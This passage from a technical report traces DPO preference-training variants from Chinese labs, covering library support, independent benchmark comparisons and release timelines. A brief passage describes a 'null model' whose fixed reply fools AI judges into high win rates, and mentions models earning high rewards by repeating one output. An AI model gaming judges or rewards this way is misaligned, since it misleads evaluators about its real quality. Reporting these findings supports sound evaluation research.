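MPO is the only Chinese variant clearly identified in the last column, and the laboratory that invented it also trained the model. None of these developers reports using a token-level or step-level loss. This may be partly because many token-level and step-level methods appeared in 2024, shortly before developers moved their mathematics training to GRPO.

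Lambert similarly thinks that DPO in general can produce a solid model but not the best one, because most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can reach higher performance. He finds that it suits training recipes that rely heavily on several teacher models. SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, both used DPO on reasoning text after fine-tuning. DPO therefore still has a role in training models to reason, mainly where a simple pipeline matters more than the highest score.

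### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

Chinese work influenced DPO abroad more through data than through new losses. Tsinghua University and its partners released the UltraFeedback dataset in autumn 2023. It contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from a range of models. GPT-4 scored the responses for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

Hugging Face used this data to train Zephyr. For each prompt, its researchers took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. They then ran ordinary DPO. According to Lambert, most openly developed chat models before then had only been fine-tuned, and Zephyr and similar models that autumn "opened the floodgates" for research on preference training. He calls UltraFeedback the first prominent open preference dataset with AI-written labels and says it helped start the DPO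 era.

UltraFeedback is a dataset rather than a DPO variant, because it doesn't change the loss, the unit of comparison or the training loop. It provided suitable pairs for running DPO, which few developers outside the big companies had. The dataset is still in use. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the official guide to DPO in TRL, opens with an example that trains a small Qwen model on UltraFeedback. The guide's example of a dataset with images is RLAIF-V, from the team behind RLHF-V.

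Chinese models have also supplied the responses themselves. Lambert describes delta learning, in which the gap in quality between two responses matters more than their source. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes the chosen response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the rejected one. The larger model's response is nearly always better, so no judge has to compare the two. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States used this approach for Olmo 3.

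### MPO outside China

Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) is the variant with the best evidence of use by anyone other than its inventors. According to Lambert, NVIDIA used MPO to train the released model Nemotron 3 in December 2025, in one offline stage on data scored by a language model acting as a reward model.

Lambert's short description includes the DPO and BCO losses but not the fine-tuning term, which made the clearest difference to reasoning in the original experiments, so it is unclear how closely NVIDIA followed the original recipe. Both losses come from outside China, so the Chinese contribution NVIDIA adopted was the idea of combining them.

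MPO is also easy to run in TRL. Hugging Face lets users combine several losses and gives MPO as the main example, with weights of 0.8 for DPO, 0.2 for BCO and 1 for fine-tuning. The same feature can reproduce Hunyuan-Large's combination of DPO and a fine-tuning term. MPO can't use TRL's memory-saving Liger Kernel, which works with only one loss at a time.

### The losses on TRL's menu

The `loss_type` setting in TRL's DPO trainer includes two Chinese methods, EXO (`exo_pair`) and NCA (`nca_pair`). An older release of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* already listed NCA. TRL has also offered LD-DPO, through a separate setting that reduces the weight of the extra tokens in the longer response. Most of the other `loss_type` options, including IPO, BCO and a length-normalized loss based on SimPO, come from outside China. The `robust` option is a different method from Dr. DPO and requires the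 user to estimate what share of the labels are wrong.

TRL implements only a pairwise version of EXO, `exo_pair`. Hugging Face notes that the full method compares more than two responses and approaches PPO as their number grows. The theoretical case for EXO is weakest for pairs. Hugging Face also recommends setting the allowance for label errors, $\varepsilon$, to 0.001. EXO then keeps widening the reward margin until it reaches about 6.9. With beta at 0.1, the two responses' log-ratios would have to differ by 69, compared with 5 in the example from the first section. Training would therefore rarely reach the finite margin at which EXO stops, which is one of its main differences from DPO.

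Training libraries tend to include methods that are easy to add. EXO and NCA use the same four log-probabilities for each pair as DPO, so a programmer can add either in a few lines of code. TDPO also needs the trained and reference models' probabilities for every possible next token at every position, to compute its KL term. TIS-DPO needs a weight for each token, which most preference datasets don't include.

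Step-DPO doesn't need its own option in a training library because an ordinary DPO trainer can compute its loss, so lists of options may miss some of its users. Coding difficulty can't explain every omission, because Dr. DPO takes only one extra line of code and isn't listed.

Other libraries add little independent support for EXO and NCA. EasyDeL offers both under the same names as TRL, which suggests that its developers copied the list. Two more libraries based their DPO code on TRL but offered fewer options. An early version of PyTorch's torchtune library had four options in its *DPOLoss*, none of them EXO or NCA. The library from Cerebras, an American chip company, also has four, including DPOP, an American method that, like NCA, tries to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely.

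EXO and NCA are in TRL, so a great many people can use them, and a maintainer once thought them worth adding. Their inclusion isn't evidence of how many people do use them. TRL's default is still the original DPO loss, and none of the developers in the table of released models reports using EXO or NCA.

### Chinese training software

Several widely used toolkits come from Chinese institutions, but they have probably done more to spread plain DPO than to spread its Chinese variants. LLaMA-Factory, which began at Beihang University in Beijing, lets users fine-tune a model through a configuration file or a web page. Besides DPO, its main preference methods are KTO and SimPO, which are American, and ORPO, which is Korean.

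Alibaba's ms-swift offers a similar range and builds on TRL's trainers, so it can use TRL's loss options without separate code for each. OpenRLHF, an open-source project designed for large PPO runs, has supported DPO, IPO and cDPO. Here cDPO means conservative DPO, which Lambert traces to the original DPO paper and which softens the loss to allow for wrong labels. The critical-token method from Tencent and Tsinghua, also called cDPO, is unrelated.

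ERNIEKit, Baidu's toolkit for ERNIE 4.5, supports DPO as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. Many outside developers already know DPO, which is a good reason to include it in a toolkit meant to help them adapt the models.

ByteDance's verl is a reinforcement learning library whose main algorithms are PPO, GRPO and their relatives. It also supports PRIME, which uses DPO's implicit reward to score tokens during reinforcement learning. DPO itself is more prominent in verl-omni, the image and sound extension, which supports online DPO training for Qwen-Image and offline DPO training for Qwen3-Omni and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The offline examples need no reward model during training, and the Qwen-Image example also runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. An update takes 1,188 seconds on 16 Ascend chips, nearly three times as long as on four NVIDIA chips.

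## Whether the reported gains hold up in independent tests

Nearly every gain described so far was reported by the team that invented the method. That team chose the baselines and tests, and had good reason to tune its own loss more carefully than the old one. A gain is more credible if researchers start every method from the same model, train it on the same data, and tune it with equal effort. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since the seed sets the order of the examples and so changes the final model. Finally, they should use a test they didn't consult while choosing the settings.

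### How large a gain has to be

A test is a sample of the problems a model might face, so its score contains some luck. With $n$ problems and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{5000}} \approx 0.007$$

for a model that solves 55% of MATH's 5,000 problems. That is 0.7 points. For the difference between two separate scores, it is about 1 point.

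Two equally good models would therefore differ by at least one point about a third of the time, and by at least three points about 0.3% of the time. So a 1-point gain is weak evidence that a model is better, and a 3-point gain is strong evidence. Step-DPO's 0.8-point lead over DPO on the smaller Qwen2 model is weak evidence, and Step-Controlled DPO's 2.0-point lead on one Mistral model is between weak and strong.

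Researchers can reduce the uncertainty without a new experiment by comparing the models' existing answers problem by problem, because problems that both solve or both miss drop out of the calculation. Suppose exactly one model solves 500 of the 5,000 problems, and the new model solves 275 of those. The gain is still 1 point, but its standard error is now $\sqrt{500}/5000$, or 0.45 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40.

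A 30-problem AIME exam provides little evidence for or against a reported gain. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and at 10% accuracy the standard error is 5.5 points. If two models' results differ on only three problems, and the same model solves all three, there is a one in eight chance that it would have done so even if the models were equally good.

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain DPO under five seeds, and its GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same method would typically differ by about three points.

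### Nine methods in one survey

For their 2025 survey, Liu, Fang and colleagues trained four models with each of nine methods, following SimPO's set-up, and averaged the scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. RRHF is the only Chinese method among the nine.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned only | DPO | RRHF | Range over nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
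| Mistral-7B, base | 25.4 | 26.8 | 25.2 | 25.2–31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 31.9 | 33.9 | 31.7 | 31.7–35.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 32.6–34.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.7 | 37.3–38.7 |

RRHF ranks last on both base models but first, by a tenth of a point, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ORPO, the Korean method, is similarly inconsistent, ranking first on the Mistral base model with 31.6 and last on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On the Mistral base model, 60% of its lead over DPO comes from one test, IFEval. Liu, Fang and colleagues write that ORPO did best on both base models, but SLiC-HF, a method from Google, scores higher in their figures for the Llama base model.

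All nine methods made Mistral-7B-Instruct slightly worse. The differences on the two Instruct models are small enough to be mostly noise. GPQA, one of the six tests, has only about 450 questions, so its standard error alone is about two points. The survey also gives only one score per method, with no repeated runs.

### Losses compared after equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the company T-Tech made a more careful comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They trained with eight losses, including Tsinghua's NCA, and tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. Most of the advantages claimed in earlier papers disappeared. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%.

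One difference that held up was the lead of pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two rewards, over pointwise losses, which push each reward up or down separately. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pairwise losses scored from 19.0 (DPO) to 21.5 (SimPO) on Arena-Hard, while the four pointwise losses scored from 13.5 to 17.3, with NCA at 15.1. The margins of error are roughly two points, so NCA's deficit is probably real, but SimPO's lead over DPO may not be. Mistral-7B showed the same split. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the methods were hard to tell apart.

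Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss wastes model capacity by continuing to adjust the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. They expect this to matter at intermediate difficulty, where the model has some spare capacity but not enough to both make these adjustments and fix the pairs it ranks incorrectly. This is a hypothesis, though their controlled experiments support it.

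When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, pairwise losses such as DPO's did as well as pointwise losses such as NCA's, or better. This casts some doubt on NCA's best claim, its advantage over DPO in reasoning. In the Eurus experiments, NCA led mostly because DPO made the model worse. NCA may be useful mainly as a safeguard against DPO runs that go wrong, and careful tuning provides some of the same protection.

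EXO has fared no better than NCA. For *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, a project led by Google, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter model. They gave every algorithm the same budget and chose the settings after talking to the methods' inventors. EXO wasn't in the leading group, which consisted of DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (an older and simpler reinforcement learning method) and imitation of the best of several samples. However, their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the study didn't test ordinary offline DPO. They also estimate that the model judging the win rates was right only 70% of the time.

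Li's study covers the most variants. Li compared DPO with 19 others on GSM8K, with five runs each, and found none significantly better. EXO averaged 2.2 points below DPO, and β-DPO averaged 4.0 points below, with very unstable training. SimPO was 11.5 points worse, the only significant difference. Li's strict significance threshold is appropriate because testing 19 methods at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive by chance.

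The evidence in that study is weaker than its headline claim, though. Results vary so much between runs that a variant with scores as inconsistent as DPO's would have to beat it by about six points to pass the threshold, so the experiment can't rule out gains of one or two points. Li used each method's published default settings without tuning them. The paper describes EXO as an "exponentiated gradient" method, which isn't what Ji and colleagues proposed, so the code may not implement their loss. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, apparently because of a bug in how the software passed on the seed. It is hard to see how identical training could produce the varied test scores Li reports.

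### Data, tuning and model size

The effect of the loss is easier to judge when compared with the effects of other choices. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept plain DPO and its settings fixed and changed only the preference dataset. The table lists their results alongside those of the other studies.

| What changed | Model and test | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
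| Loss, nine methods (Liu, Fang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B base, average of six tests | 31.7–35.1 | 3.4 |
| Loss, eight tuned methods (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 13.5–21.5 | 8.0 |
| Data, five datasets (Djuhera and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, average of 14 tests | 50.2–54.0 | 3.8 |
| Data, the same five | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 14.9–22.7 | 7.8 |
| ORPO without and with a separate fine-tuning stage (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 14.8–24.1 | 9.3 |
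| Model size, 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (Li) | Qwen2.5 with DPO, GSM8K | 34.0–83.9 | 49.9 |

Model size affects scores far more than any other factor, even allowing for differences in how Li tested the two sizes. Average scores vary over nearly the same range when the data changes as when the loss changes.

But most of the range for losses lies below DPO's score, which is no help to a developer who already uses DPO. In the survey, the best loss on the Llama base model beat DPO by 1.2 points. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, the best dataset beat UltraFeedback, the usual choice, by 2.6 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen. Some of that gain may come from the quantity of data rather than its quality. Still, a reward model's scores contradicted 20–30% of the labels in four of the five datasets, so there is plenty of data to clean up.

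A team that tunes its own method but leaves the baseline at its default settings can report a large gain even if its loss function is no better. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta setting to ORPO and to ASFT, a related method, and then tuned it, the AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 3.5 and 8.3 points respectively.

Model size also changes which method performs best. SimPO was the worst of Li's offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, partly because it followed the expected answer format more reliably. This is a reason for caution about TDPO and β-DPO, whose inventors tested them only on small models.

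### The Tsinghua case for PPO

A Chinese team, mainly from Tsinghua, also challenged DPO itself. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while the makers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. They combined a theoretical argument with tests on dialogue, safety and programming.

Xu and colleagues prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO. For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and never gives answer C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B and ignores C, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% minimizes the loss just as well as one that always gives A. PPO would never produce the first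 policy, because its KL penalty on C would be infinite.

The loss permits this outcome, but that doesn't prove that training produces it. Likelihood displacement suggests that milder cases do occur. In a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 11% to 23%.

In the safety experiment, Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on safe responses. The model then gave safe answers 71.8% of the time after DPO and 99.6% after PPO. Iterative DPO raised the rate to 99.9%, but with much lower helpfulness scores than PPO. The gaps were largest in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, it solved none and often produced meaningless code.

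The dialogue results are less decisive. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Human judges also preferred PPO's answers more often, 45% to 29%.

The study also re-tested RRHF and PRO, and both did poorly. On the Helpful and Harmless data, a reward model not used in training gave them scores of 0.523 and 0.529, compared with 0.532 for the fine-tuned starting model, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. RRHF's developers had found that it matched PPO, and PRO's developers had found that it beat DPO. Xu and colleagues don't describe how they tuned RRHF and PRO, so better tuning might have raised these scores.

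The main objection to the comparison between PPO and DPO is also unequal tuning. Xu and colleagues found three changes that raised PPO's score on easy programming problems from 18.0% to 44.4%. For DPO, they searched over batch sizes and checked a few values of beta, but kept one learning rate. PPO also learned from fresh samples throughout, so part of its lead comes from on-policy data rather than the PPO formula. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than fine-tuning on programming, so the paper's claim that PPO wins in all cases is too strong.

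Later researchers have taken up the criticism of fixed data more than the enthusiasm for PPO. In a Zhejiang-led survey, Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO for well-defined tasks on a limited budget, and classic RLHF for open-ended or long tasks and complex reasoning. Spangher and colleagues note that a series of American studies found PPO slightly ahead on several benchmarks, but in their own experiments DPO with fresh preferences did better than PPO. In Li's study, a version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, but by less than 0.1 points on MATH. Training on fresh samples seems to help, though not everywhere, and it can be done without PPO.

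### AI judges and what they miss

Most of the chat results come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use an AI judge instead of slower, more expensive human testing. In the Tsinghua study, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 60% of comparisons when ties counted as a separate verdict.

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 includes a corrected win rate that estimates the result if the answers were equally long. The correction can change the winner, so a paper's choice of which score to report can determine which method appears better. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparisons, ORPO led DPO by 24.1% to 23.4% with the correction, but DPO led by 20.0% to 17.8% without it. DPO also led on Arena-Hard, which usually has no such correction.

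Correcting for length doesn't make the judge reliable. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. The reply was written to mislead the judge, without access to the test questions, and it achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of ten on MT-bench. This shows that a high win rate can come from something other than good answers, but not that any variant cheated, since no ordinary training run would produce such a reply. Preference training could produce weaker versions of the same trick, particularly if similar models label the training pairs and judge the test.

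Chat win rates are also poor measures of harmlessness and honesty, which were among the original reasons for preference training. Among the text methods, MODPO and TIS-DPO stand out because their inventors measured safety directly, and several image-reading variants aim to reduce false descriptions. Most of the others have only chat or mathematics scores. The survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues lists tests of harmful requests and truthfulness, but its own comparison uses neither. Razin and colleagues found that DPO more than halved a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests, a drop that a better chat score would not have revealed.

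Safety tests should also measure helpfulness. When Xu and colleagues removed training pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe, DPO's safety rate rose to 95.8%, but its helpfulness fell sharply. A PPO model trained on the same filtered data often declined to answer.

### The case for small gains

A small gain may be real even if a test doesn't detect it. Researchers would need about 39,000 problems to detect a true 1-point improvement four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, if they compared two models' overall scores at 55% accuracy. If they compared the results problem by problem, and these differed on a tenth of the problems, they would need about 8,000. Few tests are that large, so most experiments would miss such a gain.

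Combining several real 1-point gains would also be worthwhile if they fix different faults. CHiP is encouraging because its added terms helped far more together than separately. But many variants address the same fault, and combining two corrections for length, or two ways of keeping the chosen answer probable, is unlikely to double the benefit.

A variant may also have advantages that a peak score doesn't measure, such as TGDPO's stability under long training. Variety in the outputs matters too. Spangher and colleagues found that some models received high rewards for repeating the same output.

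The independent comparisons also leave out most of the Chinese variants. They cover RRHF, PRO, NCA, EXO and β-DPO, all of which change the loss on whole responses. The only outside tests of the token-level and step-level methods come from teams promoting a competing method, as in TBPO's comparison with TDPO and TIS-DPO.

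## How quickly the variants followed DPO

Dates help show whether Chinese groups mostly followed foreign work or reached the same ideas independently. The three relevant intervals are from the DPO paper to a variant, from the most similar foreign method to the variant, and from the variant to its first use by someone else. The second is the best measure of imitation, because a method that appears a year after DPO may still be the first of its kind.

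The first two intervals are measured between release dates on arXiv, the public repository where most machine learning researchers post papers before a conference or journal publishes them. The DPO paper appeared there on 29 May 2023.

### Fifteen variants and their nearest counterparts

Choosing a counterpart takes judgment. The table pairs RRHF with SLiC-HF, Google's ranking method, and NCA with DPOP, which is also designed to keep the probability of the chosen response high. The three step-level methods share one counterpart, a tree-search form of iterative DPO that Xie and colleagues, mainly at the National University of Singapore, released on 1 May 2024. Months are rounded, and a negative number means that the Chinese paper came first.

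| Variant | First release | Lead institution | Months after DPO | Nearest foreign counterpart | Months after counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | April 2023 | Alibaba | −1 | SLiC-HF, May 2023 | −1 |
| PRO | June 2023 | Peking University | 1 | DPO, 29 May 2023 | 1 |
| D3PO | 22 November 2023 | Tsinghua | 6 | Diffusion-DPO, November 2023 | 0 |
| NCA | 8 February 2024 | Tsinghua | 8 | DPOP, February 2024 | 0 |
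| DLMA | 19 February 2024 | Tsinghua and Apple | 9 | Meta's self-rewarding, 18 January 2024 | 1 |
| TDPO | 18 April 2024 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 11 | *From r to Q*, 18 April 2024 | 0 |
| RTO | April 2024 | Peking University | 11 | *From r to Q*, 18 April 2024 | 0 |
| SVPO | 16 June 2024 | Alibaba | 13 | Tree-search DPO, 1 May 2024 | 2 |
| Step-DPO | 26 June 2024 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | 13 | Tree-search DPO, 1 May 2024 | 2 |
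| Step-Controlled DPO | 30 June 2024 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | 13 | Tree-search DPO, 1 May 2024 | 2 |
| LD-DPO | September 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan | 15 | Stanford's length penalty, March 2024 | 6 |
| MPO | November 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 18 | IRPO, April 2024 | 7 |
| SCIR | February 2025 | Fudan University | 21 | CREAM, October 2024 | 4 |
| Process-based self-rewarding | 5 March 2025 | Nanjing University | 21 | Meta's self-rewarding, 18 January 2024 | 14 |
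| TGDPO | June 2025 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | 25 | SePO, August 2024 | 10 |

The variants came a median of 13 months after DPO but only two months after their nearest foreign counterparts. These medians are a rough guide because they cover some of the better-known methods, not a random sample. They suggest that a long gap after DPO usually reflects when researchers everywhere took up a problem rather than how long Chinese groups took to copy a solution.

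The five papers that trailed their counterparts by the longest all date from September 2024 or later. Chinese groups may have been slowing down or turning to refinements. The pattern is also partly an effect of the comparison method, because a later paper has more earlier work to resemble.

### Methods that came before DPO

RRHF came out before DPO, so it can't be a response to it. Yuan and colleagues took their ranking loss from earlier work on summarization and removed its margins, which were slow to tune and didn't seem to help. They describe RAFT, Dong and colleagues' method from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, as contemporary with theirs. RAFT fine-tunes a model on its highest-reward samples. *An alternative of PPO towards alignment* announced it the same month as RRHF.

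RRHF also anticipated part of iterative DPO. Yuan and colleagues sampled new responses from their trained model and trained again on them. In 100 human comparisons, the second-round model won ten, lost none and tied 90. The improvement was modest, but the experiment came eight months before Xiong and colleagues published their theory of iterative preference learning. Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling during training, which took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with four to six hours for training on responses prepared in advance.

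RRHF is a separate method rather than an early version of DPO. It has no reference model, and its developers didn't derive it from the KL-constrained objective. But two groups in China and Hong Kong were already looking for simpler substitutes for PPO that spring, so DPO reached people who were working on the same problem.

### Near-simultaneous releases

TDPO and Stanford's *From r to Q* both came out on 18 April 2024. arXiv numbers papers from all fields in order of arrival, and these two are 359 apart, in a month when it received several hundred papers a day. Neither team could have read the other's paper on arXiv before writing its own.

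The coincidence is less surprising because Zeng and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues shared a starting point. PPO already treated each token as an action, and Yuan and colleagues described their PPO baseline that way in 2023. Applying the same view to DPO was an obvious next step, though the two groups reached different conclusions from it.

A similar coincidence occurred with diffusion models. Yang and colleagues released D3PO on 22 November 2023, 177 days after DPO. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which presents Diffusion-DPO, reached arXiv 323 papers earlier, probably within the preceding day. Both papers appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference that had closed submissions on 17 November. Researchers often release a paper just after submitting it, so a shared deadline can make two projects look closer in time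 than they were.

Three step-level methods appeared within two weeks in June 2024. Alibaba's SVPO came first, on June 16. Lai and colleagues released Step-DPO on June 26, 394 days after DPO. A different laboratory at the same Hong Kong university released Step-Controlled DPO on June 30, 398 days after DPO. Four days was too short for the second laboratory to build its dataset and train its models in response to Step-DPO.

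Foreign groups were working on step-level training at the same time. An August 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues, a different team that developed SePO, lists Step-DPO and SVPO alongside the method from Xie's group in Singapore and one by Setlur and colleagues in the United States, also from June. The Singapore paper had been public for about eight weeks when Step-DPO appeared. It could have influenced how the Step-DPO team presented its work, but eight weeks was probably too short for the whole project, which included 10,000 checked pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

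### Self-rewarding: a month or a year

Self-rewarding looks like the clearest case of one paper following another. Zhang and colleagues released process-based self-rewarding on 5 March 2025, 412 days after Meta's paper, and say they are building on it. Seven days earlier, in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had used a different method to train models to judge and revise their own mathematical answers.

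A much earlier paper makes the year-long delay harder to generalize. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, released a method called DLMA on 19 February 2024, only 32 days after Meta's paper. DLMA gives a model two opposing instructions, for example to follow strict safety rules and to ignore them, and collects one answer $a_1$ under the good instruction $p_+$ and another, $a_2$, under the bad one $p_-$. The model then scores the pair by how much each instruction changes the probability of each answer to the question $q$:

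$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

This score, limited to a fixed range, becomes a margin in the DPO loss. If the good instruction makes the first answer 20 times as likely as the bad instruction does, and the second answer half as likely, $R$ is about 3.7.

On a safety dataset from Peking University, GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter DLMA model's answers 40% of the time and those of a model trained with RLHF on human labels 38% of the time. This is closer to a draw, though Liu and colleagues present it as surpassing RLHF. GPT-4 also preferred DLMA's answers to those of a model trained with DPO on human labels, by 45% to 34%.

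Like Meta's method, DLMA has the model label its own training pairs, but it doesn't use written judgments or run for several rounds. Liu and colleagues trace their opposing prompts to RLCD, a 2023 method, so they may have started well before Meta's paper appeared. DLMA came almost four months before *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, which also computes its labels from probability ratios.

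DLMA barely counts as Chinese, however. Its first author was a Tsinghua student interning at Apple, and six of its eight authors worked only at Apple. Without DLMA, the earliest self-rewarding variants in the table date from February and March 2025. The lag behind Meta's variant is therefore either one month or about 13, depending on whether this one borderline paper counts, and neither figure is much evidence about Chinese research in general.

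### DPO's slow start in 2023

Counting from DPO's publication in May 2023 makes most variants look slower to appear than they were, because DPO became practical only that autumn, with the open models Zephyr and Tülu 2. Lambert recalls that in May many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools.

If the count starts on 1 October 2023 instead, every lag shrinks by 125 days. Step-DPO's lag falls from 13 months to nine, TDPO's from 11 to seven, and D3PO's from six to less than two. The later start best suits variants that fix problems people notice only after running DPO, such as chosen answers becoming less likely or mathematics scores falling. It is less suitable for ideas that follow from the derivation. MODPO came out in October 2023, so its developers had probably started before good recipes for DPO were public.

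The later start helps explain why nine of the 15 variants in the table date from 2024. It doesn't change how far a Chinese variant trailed its foreign counterpart, because foreign groups had to wait for the same data and settings. Lambert remembers that work on DPO methods in 2024 was as exciting as reinforcement learning became in 2025.

New variants were still appearing three years after DPO. Nguyen and colleagues in Vietnam released TBPO in May 2026. *TD-DPO* (2026) followed in July with a token-level method that discourages models from flattering or simply agreeing with users in conversations about autism therapy. Its review of the field names ten token-level methods. Only one of these, TDPO, is also in the list of six that Yang and colleagues gave in August 2024.

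### From release to outside use

The time from a variant's release to its use by other organizations is the hardest interval to measure, because few variants have been used elsewhere. The clearest figure is for MPO, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in November 2024 and NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 in December 2025, 13 months later. Data could spread much faster, as when Hugging Face trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback in the same autumn that Tsinghua and its partners released the dataset.

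Other researchers took up some methods sooner. Fu and colleagues put TDPO's sequential KL term into CHiP in January 2025, nine months after TDPO's release. RISE reused Step-DPO's loss before the end of 2024, within about six months of Step-DPO's appearance, and Zhang and colleagues used a very similar loss 252 days after Step-DPO appeared. All three were research experiments, though, not released models.

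Thirteen months is a long time in this field. Step-DPO appeared only about seven months before DeepSeek-R1 turned attention to GRPO. If adoption normally takes a year, the step-level methods had too little time to be adopted, whatever their merits. One case can't establish what is normal, though. An average over several adopted methods would make adoption look too quick, because it would leave out the variants that nobody has adopted.

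### Limits of the dates

TDPO appeared at ICML 2024, which closed submissions on 1 February, so a version existed at least 11 weeks before its arXiv release. The Stanford paper went to a conference with a deadline at the end of March. Either team could have worked on the token-level view for months before submitting, so neither the release dates nor the submission deadlines show who thought of it first.

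Small differences in dates can also come from the day of the week. Step-Controlled DPO is dated Sunday, 30 June, but arXiv didn't make it public until July. Years in reference lists are even less reliable. *TD-DPO* dates both TIS-DPO and SePO to 2025, although their first versions appeared in 2024, so measuring lags from its list would add months to both.

A list of published variants leaves out failed attempts and anything a company kept private. A developer in China or elsewhere may have compared single steps long before June 2024 without publishing the work. If American companies published less of their training research than Chinese universities did, publication dates would make the Chinese groups look quicker than they were.

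The papers' author lists make it hard to describe the variants as one country following another. Microsoft Research lists TDPO among its publications, and Apple lists DLMA among its own. The Nanjing paper on self-rewarding has co-authors at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Manchester.

Some variants also follow their own authors' earlier work more closely than anyone else's. Liu and colleagues followed DLMA with TIS-DPO within a year, and the version of TIS-DPO that needs less computation applies DLMA's opposing prompts to single tokens instead of whole answers. Jiaya Jia is the last-named author of both Step-DPO and *TGDPO*, which appeared a year later. The table puts TGDPO ten months after a British-led method, but TGDPO may draw as much on what a Hong Kong laboratory learned from Step-DPO as on that method.
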